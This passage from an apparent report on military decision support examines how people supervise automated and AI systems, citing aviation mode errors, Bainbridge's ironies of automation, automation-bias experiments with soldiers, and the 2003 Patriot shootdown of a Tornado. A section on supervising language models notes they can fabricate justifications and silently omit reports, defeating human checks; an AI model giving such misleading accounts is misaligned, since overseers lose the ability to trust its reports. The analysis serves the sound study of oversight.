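Modes can also change automatically. In the automatic changes that pilots reported most often, they had selected a fixed rate of climb or descent that was taking the airspeed out of its permitted range. The system then switched modes to keep the speed within that range. This is a sensible safeguard, but a pilot who misses the switch sees the aircraft's vertical speed change dramatically for no apparent reason.

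Woods and Sarter attribute such incidents to poor coordination between crew and machine. They reject the explanation designers gave them, that the equipment had "performed as designed" and the pilots had been erratic, and they also reject other people's view that over-automation is to blame. The cause matters for function allocation because an engineer could prevent the failed descent without changing the level of automation. Instead of giving the job back to the pilots, the engineer could add one line to the display: "Not descending: cruise altitude set to 31,000 feet."

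But better messages can't solve everything, because a machine with 40 modes needs a great many of them, and its users have to understand them under pressure. Training managers complained to Woods and Sarter that they had too little time to teach new systems. One said the most important thing to learn was when to switch the automation off. If users can learn only a small part of what a machine does, removing some functions may be safer than explaining them all.

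### Modes in a headquarters

Crews of air-defence systems such as the American Patriot can choose between modes that leave more or less of an engagement to the computer. Other parts of a command system rarely have explicit modes, but they have settings that work in the same way. The examples below are invented.

| Setting | A change to it | What the staff may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement rule | A gun's automatic setting now covers only the northern sector | The gun will stop a drone coming from the east |
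| Filter | The map hides reports older than 48 hours | Nobody has ever reported a market near the warehouse |
| Confidence threshold | The detector shows vehicles above 0.8 instead of 0.6 | Traffic has fallen |
| Model version | A new language model writes shorter summaries | The reports contain no doubts about the target |

Suppose the night shift in the targeting cell raises the detector's threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 because the detector keeps marking snowploughs. Sixty trucks pass the warehouse on each of two nights, but the detector shows 45 of them on the night with the old threshold and 20 on the night with the new one. The morning shift compares the two nights and reports that traffic has dropped by more than half. The officer concludes that the enemy has stopped moving rockets and sends the drones elsewhere.

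Every label on the screen is correct, so an analyst who checks the labels will find nothing wrong. As with the old cruise altitude, someone changed the situation for a good reason but nobody updated the rest of the system, and people may not notice the mistake until rockets start landing.

Changes of software version can confuse the people supervising a machine. In Sarter and Woods's survey, 54 reports concerned data entry, and many of these arose because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight software at once. Pilots entered an altitude restriction in the format that one version required, and another version rejected it with the message "Invalid Entry", which did not help them find the right format. They were often short of time, and in some cases the problem contributed to a breach of an assigned altitude.

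When a system rejects an entry, the pilot can at least see that something is wrong. A language model, however, will usually accept a request written for its predecessor and produce a fluent answer. An analyst who learned that the old model exaggerates threats may make a mode error by discounting a warning from the new model, which does not exaggerate, and no error message will reveal the mistake.

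Machines also tend to cause trouble when operators are already busy. Under the escalation principle that Woods and Sarter describe, people need to monitor, communicate and process more information as a situation becomes stranger, faster or more critical. If the software needs extra attention in those situations too, operators have to work out what a filter is hiding when they have the least time.

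### Bainbridge's ironies

Clearer displays would make surprises rarer, but they would not keep an inactive person skilled and alert. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, using chemical plants, power stations and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. It argues that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator may become.

Some designers regard the operator as unreliable and therefore automate as much as they can. But designers make errors too, and the operator still has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

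Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators can move an industrial plant from one steady output to another smoothly, with few adjustments. Novices overshoot and then overcorrect, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent enough time only watching may perform like a novice. Yet people have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

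The person who takes over also lacks recent knowledge of the process, as Fitts and colleagues had warned. Bainbridge observes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this and must act on minimal information. In the targeting cell, an analyst whose detector fails at 3 a.m. would have to judge the trucks at the warehouse without having watched the road that night.

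People also struggle to keep their attention on a display where little happens. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot do so effectively for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Supervisors sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

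Bainbridge's most serious irony is that engineers install a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". If the computer considers more factors, more quickly, than a person can, the operator cannot verify each decision in real time. The operator can only decide whether the result seems acceptable, using the same judgement that the engineers considered inadequate.

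This last step is too strong for some military tasks, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Software may take an hour to find one possible launcher in a huge collection of images, but an analyst who opens that image may see within seconds that the object is a snowplough. The supervisor's task is close to impossible when there is no quick independent check, for example when software combines 200 reports to assign a building a military value of 8. It is also impossible when the check is quick but the person has no time for it, as with the planner who has 14 seconds for each strike.

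Bainbridge's evidence about lost skill comes from studies that compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones. These studies show which abilities an operator could lose by only watching a machine, but not how long the loss takes, which depends on the skill. Bainbridge thinks fine judgements of timing and of how strongly to adjust a control are especially vulnerable, whereas the ability to recognise a vehicle may last much longer.

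The larger danger may come with the next generation of staff. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills. A headquarters could face the same problem if its new analysts have only ever checked labels.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so trainees should practise general problem-solving as well as set responses. Ironically, the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

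### When attention moves elsewhere

In the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cites, people watched displays on which little happened. Supervisors in a headquarters usually have other work as well. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied people who supervised automation while doing other tasks. For some, the automation's reliability was constant, and for others it varied over time. After about 20 minutes under automatic control, the people supervising automation of constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or varied.

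The researchers call this complacency, though it can be reasonable rather than lazy. If a detector is usually right, an analyst has good reason to look away from it to answer a telephone that keeps ringing. But an analyst who makes many small, sensible decisions to look elsewhere can miss a rare and serious error.

The good results from people who only monitored seem to conflict with Bainbridge's half-hour limit. Perhaps the experiment gave them enough failures to keep them alert, while the limit applies to displays on which very little happens. The results from people who had several tasks are probably more useful for a headquarters, since few officers can spend a whole shift watching one piece of software.

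*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on the mental workload of drivers who supervise a partly automated car. In some experiments the automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while in others their workload was similar to that of manual driving. Some researchers also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. A designer who expects supervision to free an officer for other work should therefore measure whether it does.

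### Why a better machine may not make a safer pair

Complacency has an awkward consequence for anyone who buys more accurate software. The share of errors that get past both the machine and the person is

errors that pass = machine's error rate × (1 − share of errors the person catches).

In a hypothetical example, software labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 10% of them wrong. The analysts know that it is unreliable, check it carefully and catch 80% of the errors. They miss 20 of the 100 wrong labels, or 2% of all the labels.

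The developer then delivers a version that is wrong only 2% of the time. The analysts come to rely on it and catch only 10% of its errors. Of the 20 wrong labels in every 1,000, they correct two, so 18 (1.8%) get through. The machine makes a fifth as many errors as before, but the analysts and machine together are only slightly safer.

A smaller improvement can make the pair less safe. If the new version gets 4% wrong and the analysts catch 40% of those errors, 24 wrong labels pass instead of 20. The number that pass also depends on volume. If the headquarters responds to a 2% error rate by processing 5,000 vehicles a night instead of 1,000, 90 wrong labels pass instead of the original 20.

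Even without complacency, the share of errors caught might fall because developers tend to fix the obvious mistakes first, and the ones that remain may be difficult for people too. An analyst can easily correct a detector that labels a cow as a launcher, but may make the same mistake as the detector with a launcher-shaped lorry under snow.

The calculation leaves out the errors analysts add, because they sometimes "correct" a label that was right. If they wrongly change 1% of the 980 correct labels from the better machine, they add about ten errors while removing two. The headquarters would then get more accurate labels by accepting them all unchecked. If checking takes ten seconds a label, it would also save nearly three hours of work. This is a reason not to have analysts glance at every label, but they could still supervise the machine. They might spend the same three hours much better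 on the 50 labels that could lead to a strike.

### The lumberjack effect

The calculation assumes that people perform worse as they get more help. Psychologists tested a related idea in the 2014 meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning later re-examined. Each of its 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation. The psychologists counted a system as more automated if software did more of the work at one stage of a task, or also took over a later stage. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the original analysis, defend its conclusions in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They expect more automation to improve performance while the machine works and to worsen it when the machine fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

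For each experiment, the 2014 analysis used a correlation that runs from +1, if performance rose consistently with the degree of automation, to −1, if it fell consistently. Routine performance tended to improve with more automation, with an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments. But people tended to do worse when they had to do the task by hand after the automation broke down (−0.34 across nine experiments), and they tended to be less aware of the situation (−0.29 across 11 experiments).

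The pattern was stronger in the six experiments comparing software that only gathered and analysed information with software that also selected or carried out an action. The average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, though the second figure appears to rest on only two experiments. If that figure is right, it supports leaving the choice between courses of action to the officer in the targeting cell, because people who have to choose are likely to keep a better grasp of the situation.

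A complete breakdown is also unusually easy to notice, because people can see that the software has stopped. Software that keeps running but marks snowploughs as launchers is more dangerous to a headquarters. The evidence on awareness is more relevant to this problem, since it includes some experiments in which people followed wrong advice or missed events that the software had not flagged. But that evidence is weaker, and in two of the 11 experiments awareness improved with more automation.

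There is also little evidence about how professionals respond when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning singled out four experiments because their participants were not students, but only one, with air traffic controllers, measured how well people took over after a breakdown. The controllers' performance showed no relation to the degree of automation.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through realistic procedures by hand or with increasing help from a computer. Their awareness of the situation rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The experimenters found neither the expected drop in workload nor any loss of performance when something failed.

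Wickens and colleagues raise five objections. The most important is that the fault was in the plant, not in the automation. A valve did not close, but the computerised procedures kept working, and software that helps people to manage a fault may well improve their response to it. The measure of awareness is also doubtful, because it asked operators which plant readings were important rather than what the readings were, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

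The other objections concern the data. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so there was nothing to compare with performance in a failure. It had eight crews in each condition, which may be too few to detect a real difference. Operators also reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts, though Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight. They answered the critique in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

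The experiment is good evidence that trained crews can use a highly automated aid without losing their understanding of the plant, perhaps because the aid leaves them more time to look at it. But it doesn't show how they would respond if the aid told them to open the wrong valve, and that objection seems decisive for the question of machine errors. The critics also have no strong evidence from professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that it's still unclear how relevant the effect is to complex real work.

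A headquarters therefore can't tell from published experiments how large the effect will be among its own staff. It has to test them in exercises, by having the software give wrong answers as well as by switching it off. Bainbridge warns about doing this in ordinary operations, because people who meet too many artificial failures will stop trusting the system. A designer who plants wrong labels in the analysts' queue should plant only a few, and should tell the analysts afterwards which ones were tests.

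### Supervising a language model

None of these experiments tested people supervising a language model, so the comparison is imperfect. An officer reading a summary is more active than an operator watching a steady dial, so the half-hour limit on vigilance may not apply. The officer can also ask a language model what it is doing, why, and what it will do next, and it will answer in plain English.

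Those answers are useful only if they are true. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications, so a fluent explanation of why a report is missing from a summary may have nothing to do with how the program produced that summary. A cockpit display that shows "cruise altitude 31,000 feet" reports an actual setting. An officer who trusts a language model's explanation as much as such a display may be more confident than a pilot using a machine that gives no explanation, without being any better informed.

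The effort of checking also depends on the kind of error. Suppose the program summarises 400 reports about the warehouse. If it invents a rocket delivery and cites a report for it, the officer can open that report and find the mistake in a minute. But if it leaves out the one report about a vegetable market, nothing in the summary shows that it is missing. Ruling out such an omission is close to being literally the impossible task Bainbridge described, because someone would have to read all 400 reports, which takes more than 13 hours at two minutes each.

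An analyst could read 30 of the reports each night, chosen at random, and compare them with the summary. This takes an hour and gives only a 7.5% chance of finding a particular missing report that night. But if the program leaves out one important report every night, the analyst has about a 90% chance of finding at least one within a month. By continuing to read raw reports, the analyst would also keep some of the knowledge needed to recognise an important one.

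## Do soldiers trust AI advice too much or too little?

An analyst who keeps reading raw reports learns roughly how often the software is wrong, but the officer still has to decide how far to rely on it. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting output that is as good as the alternative, or better. Experimenters have reported both errors among soldiers and civilians, but some counted how often people took the machine's advice without establishing how often they should have.

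### When a warning deserves action

Suppose software warns that an aircraft is hostile, and the warning has a probability p of being true. Acting on a false warning costs F, which covers everything lost by responding to a threat that isn't there. Ignoring a true warning costs M, the harm that a response would have prevented. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × F and ignoring the warning costs p × M, so acting is better when

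p ÷ (1 − p) > F ÷ M.

An officer should act on a warning when the odds that it is true exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the officer should sound the siren at any odds better than one to 50, a probability of about 2%. If shooting down an airliner is 20 times as bad as letting one attacker through, a missile crew should fire only when the odds that the target is an attacker are better than 20 to one, a probability of about 95%.

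The probability that a flagged track (a moving object on radar) is hostile can be very different from the accuracy of the software. A classifier might catch 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, in airspace where one track in 1,000 is hostile. Of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless tracks. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged tracks, about 9%, are hostile. That is high enough to justify sounding an alarm but far too low to justify firing a missile.

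During an attack, one track in ten might be hostile. About 92% of the tracks that the same software flags would then be hostile, so a crew that learned on quiet nights to dismiss most flags would now be wrong to do so. Odds of 11 to one still fall short of what the missile crew needs, so it should look for more evidence if it has time.

A second sensor can supply that evidence. Suppose it recognises 90% of hostile tracks and mistakes 5% of harmless ones for hostile. On the quiet night it would confirm about 89 of the 99 hostile tracks that the classifier flagged, and 50 of the 999 harmless ones, which raises the probability that a track is hostile from 9% to 64%. This assumes that the two sensors make their mistakes independently. If both misidentify the same unusual airliner, the second confirmation should raise the probability by much less.

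On a quiet night, most flags can be false alarms even if the classifier is "99% accurate", because there are few real threats to detect. An officer who dismisses ten out of 11 flags may then be relying on the software correctly, while one who fires at every flag has automation bias.

### The origin of the evidence on automation bias

In the best-known experiment on automation bias, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students perform simulated flight tasks. Skitka describes the work in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could check its advice.

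Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong recommendation six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of them. Psychologists call these misses errors of omission. Errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, were more common. The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, or 65%, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

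The students followed the aid's recommendations even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so too much trust in the aid doesn't explain their behavior well. They may have followed it because the joystick task left them little attention for the gauges.

The aid also improved the students' overall score, which retellings of the experiment often omit. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right among the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer among the 12 where it failed, so the aid was worth having unless a mistake on one of those 12 was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. In a headquarters the ratio could easily be higher, since labelling an airliner as a missile is much worse than responding slowly to a routine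 track.

Professional pilots made similar errors in a simulated flight, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Experimenters reminded them beforehand that an engine fire would show on five other indicators besides the alerting display. Almost all of them still shut down an engine when a false fire message appeared on the display. Yet they said in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

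### Nine countries and one military academy

The simulator studies tested students and airline pilots. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a military task and surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to identify aircraft in pictures as belonging to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and some identifying features hidden. In most of these rounds, after respondents answered, an adviser gave an opinion and they could change their answer. The survey randomly described the adviser as an algorithm or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing.

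Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Their willingness to follow an algorithm varied with their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated probability of switching rose from 20% for people with the least background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

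The survey is better evidence of who defers to software than of who defers too much. Its curve doesn't directly measure bias, because it counts switches to the right answer and switches to the wrong one in the same way. Respondents had also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone that unsure has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested algorithm. But the experimenters had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the algorithm was about as unreliable as the respondents, who had no way to find this out.

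Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring bias in May 2025, when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Of all the easier rounds in which the algorithm gave advice, right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and civilians in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the probability of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, as estimated with a statistical model.

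The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

By the paper's count, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures are probably too high. The paper describes a filter that keeps only the rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the number of rounds in the analysis doesn't fit that description. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an algorithm advising in four rounds out of nine, one would expect about 524 rounds with algorithmic advice before any filtering, and the analysis uses 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the software agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right,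 saw the software agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also concede that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the algorithm.

The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is better evidence, but its cause is uncertain. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered in 2025. Cadets also got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for civilians, although the difference in bias remained after the statistical model accounted for this. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training, but the study did not randomly assign people to training. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military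 right now".

### Approving strikes in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, studied a task much closer to approving an attack than identifying an aircraft in a quiz is. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a detailed replica of a decision-support system for targeting.

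Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author of the study, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The experimenters found no automation bias.

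This experiment is the most relevant evidence so far on how soldiers treat targeting software, and it contradicts a common assumption in legal and ethical writing that soldiers will approve whatever the software suggests. However, the experimenters measured a preference between the software and a human officer, and preferring the officer is an error only if the software is at least as reliable. A soldier who has worked with good intelligence officers might reasonably doubt that it is.

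Even the stronger preference for human reports when collateral damage is high could be consistent with the reliance rule. Suppose a participant thinks a human report is right 80% of the time and the software 70%, which gives odds of 4 to 1 and about 2.3 to 1. If a mistaken strike is twice as bad as a missed target, both reports justify the strike. If more civilians live nearby and a mistaken strike is three times as bad, only the human report does. The participant's opinion of the software hasn't changed, but the small difference in perceived reliability now determines whether a strike is justified.

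Distrust of software can cause strikes as well as prevent them, depending on what the software reports. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* rejected correct output from its combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner.

### Labels that made no difference

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found neither bias toward AI advice nor aversion to it. In 2024, they had 81 Australian officer cadets play the gunner of a remote weapon that protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or with a harmless object such as a camera or phone. Cadets could click a mouse to shoot, but had orders to do so only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips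 carried labels like those of computer-vision software, and some labels were wrong.

In one of the two series of clips, the object the stranger carried had a large effect on whether cadets made the correct decision. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either series, whether they were right or wrong and whether the video was sharp or blurred. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets discounted the labels because the briefing had warned them about errors, or because people trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar tool.

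The cadets may have been right to ignore the labels. If a gunner can see a rifle pointing at a colleague, a label reading "rifle" adds almost nothing, and a label reading "camera" shouldn't change the decision. A modest effect is also still possible, since 81 people and 12 clips each give imprecise estimates. The cadets might react quite differently if the figure were a few pixels wide at the edge of a thermal image.

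### Why the experiments disagree

The experimenters gave people very different tasks, and two differences seem especially important: when the advice arrived and what people could check it against.

| Experiment | When the advice came | What people could check it against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | During a busy task | Gauges and a map that were always right | Followed 65% of wrong recommendations |
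| Kahn and colleagues | After a first answer | Features of the aircraft in the picture | Cadets followed about 8% of wrong advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | With the proposed strike | Supporting detail, for some participants | Preferred human intelligence |
| Dobos and colleagues | On the video itself | Their own view of the person | No detectable effect |

When people receive advice first, they can rely on it instead of checking for themselves. The students in the simulator could wait for the aid to announce an event, and they missed events when it didn't. Cadets at West Point had to study the aircraft and commit to a judgment before they heard any advice, so they had an independent opinion to compare with it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that this design also made errors of omission impossible. A headquarters where software draws up the target list is more like the simulator, because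 the officer sees the recommendation before forming a view.

People can defer to bad AI advice even when they answer first. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians in a task designed to leave them uncertain. They reversed their own threat identifications when a robot disagreed, even though its disagreement was random. The Australian cadets who ignored the software had a clear view of the person, whereas these participants had only weak evidence of their own. People may therefore be most likely to follow bad advice when their own evidence is too weak to show that it is wrong.

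Workload probably also matters, as it did in the earlier experiments on complacency. Skitka's students had several tasks at once, while the survey respondents saw one picture at a time.

The surveys were also short, with a median completion time of 12 minutes. Cadets received no feedback after the practice rounds, so they had little opportunity to become complacent.

High stakes could make people rely on AI advice less or more. An officer who may kill civilians has a strong reason to check the advice. But Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine because doing so spreads the blame if something goes wrong. A survey can't easily reproduce either pressure. The West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of a course for completing the survey and faced no penalty for wrong answers.

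### From a survey to a war

The aversion to AI advice found in the Israeli experiments makes it unlikely that soldiers defer to machines by nature. It is much weaker evidence that an officer will scrutinise software's recommendations in the third month of a campaign, with a queue of targets and a commander asking why the list isn't finished.

Participants in an experiment can reject a strike without real consequences, such as leaving rockets in a warehouse, and they can take as long as they need. Extra detail closed the gap between human and machine intelligence for people who had time to read it, but Sankar's planner, with 14 seconds for each strike, would hardly have time to open it.

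What people say about machines is an even weaker guide. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets who received ethical advice from a robot or a person, one cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of the cadets advised by the robot reported following it blindly. But the pilots who shut down a healthy engine also believed that a single message was not enough, so they would have given equally reassuring answers. *Black Box Warfare* is better evidence than a questionnaire because its participants had to approve or reject particular strikes, but those decisions were still hypothetical.

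A short survey also leaves out the effects of fatigue. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment in which people looked for undersea threats using software that pointed out possible targets. Tired participants used the software about as sensibly as alert ones did, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A tired officer on a night shift may therefore be less inclined to ask for a second opinion on a false alarm.

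Orders can also override an individual's caution. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting mistakes would come from the organisation, so experiments on individuals wouldn't detect them.

Even if aversion to AI advice persists in war, it may not reduce the number of mistaken strikes. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. Officers who rejected half of the system's suggestions would still approve more than 9,000 a year. If 2% of those were wrong, there would be over 180 mistaken strikes, more than all the targets the human process found.

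Shereshevsky calls the work "a single study with clear limitations", but also makes the fair complaint that claims of automation bias in targeting often rest on no data about targeting. Better evidence would have to come from records of real decisions that show what the software recommended, what the officer did, how long the decision took and whether the recommendation was right. Nobody has published such records for a wartime targeting system, so disputes about how carefully officers checked Lavender's suggestions in Gaza remain hard to resolve.

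### When a pair does worse than its better member

Correct reliance on AI matters to a headquarters only as a means to good decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared how well people, AI and the two together performed in 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed the 370 comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

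People with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, as officers do when they approve or reject a target. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as happens with decision support in a headquarters.

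When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed either one alone (+0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

In one set of experiments, adding a person to the AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the pair 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the pair 90%. If people and AI made their errors independently, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the time on reviews and 95% on birds. People who knew birds came close to the 95%, probably because they could tell when the AI was wrong. People who couldn't recognise a fake review also couldn't tell when the AI had misjudged one, so they overruled it in the wrong cases.

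This is the problem Bainbridge described, in which operators have to check a system that makes better decisions than they do. These experiments give an idea of its size. Headquarters will face it more often as their software improves.

The averages don't justify removing the officer, though. To rely on either the officer or the AI alone, a headquarters has to know in advance which is better, and the answer may change with conditions such as snow. Accuracy scores also treat all mistakes alike, but a person who slightly lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent the worst errors. Vaccaro and colleagues note that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the useful comparison is between people working with AI and people working alone. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and few of the participants resembled a targeting staff.

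Language models have not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 result, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened.

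Human-AI pairs did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The earlier review found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The newer evidence is a correlation, since experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. Still, it supports giving analysts and software separate jobs over having both judge the same target and letting the analyst decide when they disagree.

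### What explanations change

Designers often have the software explain itself so that people will rely on it appropriately. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanatory features reduced aversion to the AI and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, but in the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained its output.

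If the AI is better at the task than the person, anything that makes the person follow it more often will raise the score, even a persuasive explanation with no useful content. A larger gain over people working alone therefore doesn't prove that the explanations helped anyone spot errors. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, found that doctors who trusted the system more made better use of its correct advice but were worse at resisting its incorrect advice.

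Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs encourage people to check an output for themselves, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. In the targeting cell, it would therefore be better to show the officer the original image and the date of the latest report than a paragraph on why the site is probably military.

Suppose the software recommends 100 sites, of which 80 are military and 20 civilian, and an officer who sees no explanations approves half of each, or 40 military and ten civilian. If the display adds fluent reasons for every site, the officer approves 70% of each, or 56 military sites and 14 civilian ones. If it shows the original images instead, the officer still approves 56 military sites but can see the market stalls and approves only four civilian ones. Both displays reduce aversion to the software's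 advice, but a headquarters that counted only approvals would rate the first more successful, with 70 approvals to 60, even though it led the officer to approve ten more civilian sites.

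## What do air defence accidents show about too much and too little automation?

For decades, air-defence crews have made judgements like those in the experiments on AI advice, but with live missiles that can kill people if the crew misjudges a target. They often have only a minute or two to decide. After the worst mistakes, military inquiries reconstructed what the machines displayed and what the crews believed. These inquiries cover few events, but they describe real decisions in more detail than any experiment has.

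A system called identification friend or foe (IFF) was central to several of the cases. A ship or ground station sends a coded radio query to an aircraft, and the aircraft's transponder sends a coded reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. If there is no reply, the aircraft may be an enemy, its transponder may be broken, or the equipment that sent the query may be faulty.

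### A Tornado on its way home

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing both crew. Patriot is a ground-based system whose radar and computer track aircraft and missiles and guide interceptors towards them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found.

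The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The board found that they had complied with their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence.

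Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile from its flight profile and other characteristics, including the missing IFF reply. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a jet beginning its descent. The board thought they should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

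The battery's crew had almost nothing to check the symbol against. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the aircrew may have had no cockpit warning of it. The battery could have sent a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could answer, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

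The board also criticised the crew's training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, thinks in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that the risk of pausing was acceptable because nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in that area. That is a good argument for changing the criteria and the rules before the war, but it is less convincing as a criticism of a crew who had one minute to decide and saw a symbol on their screen heading towards them.

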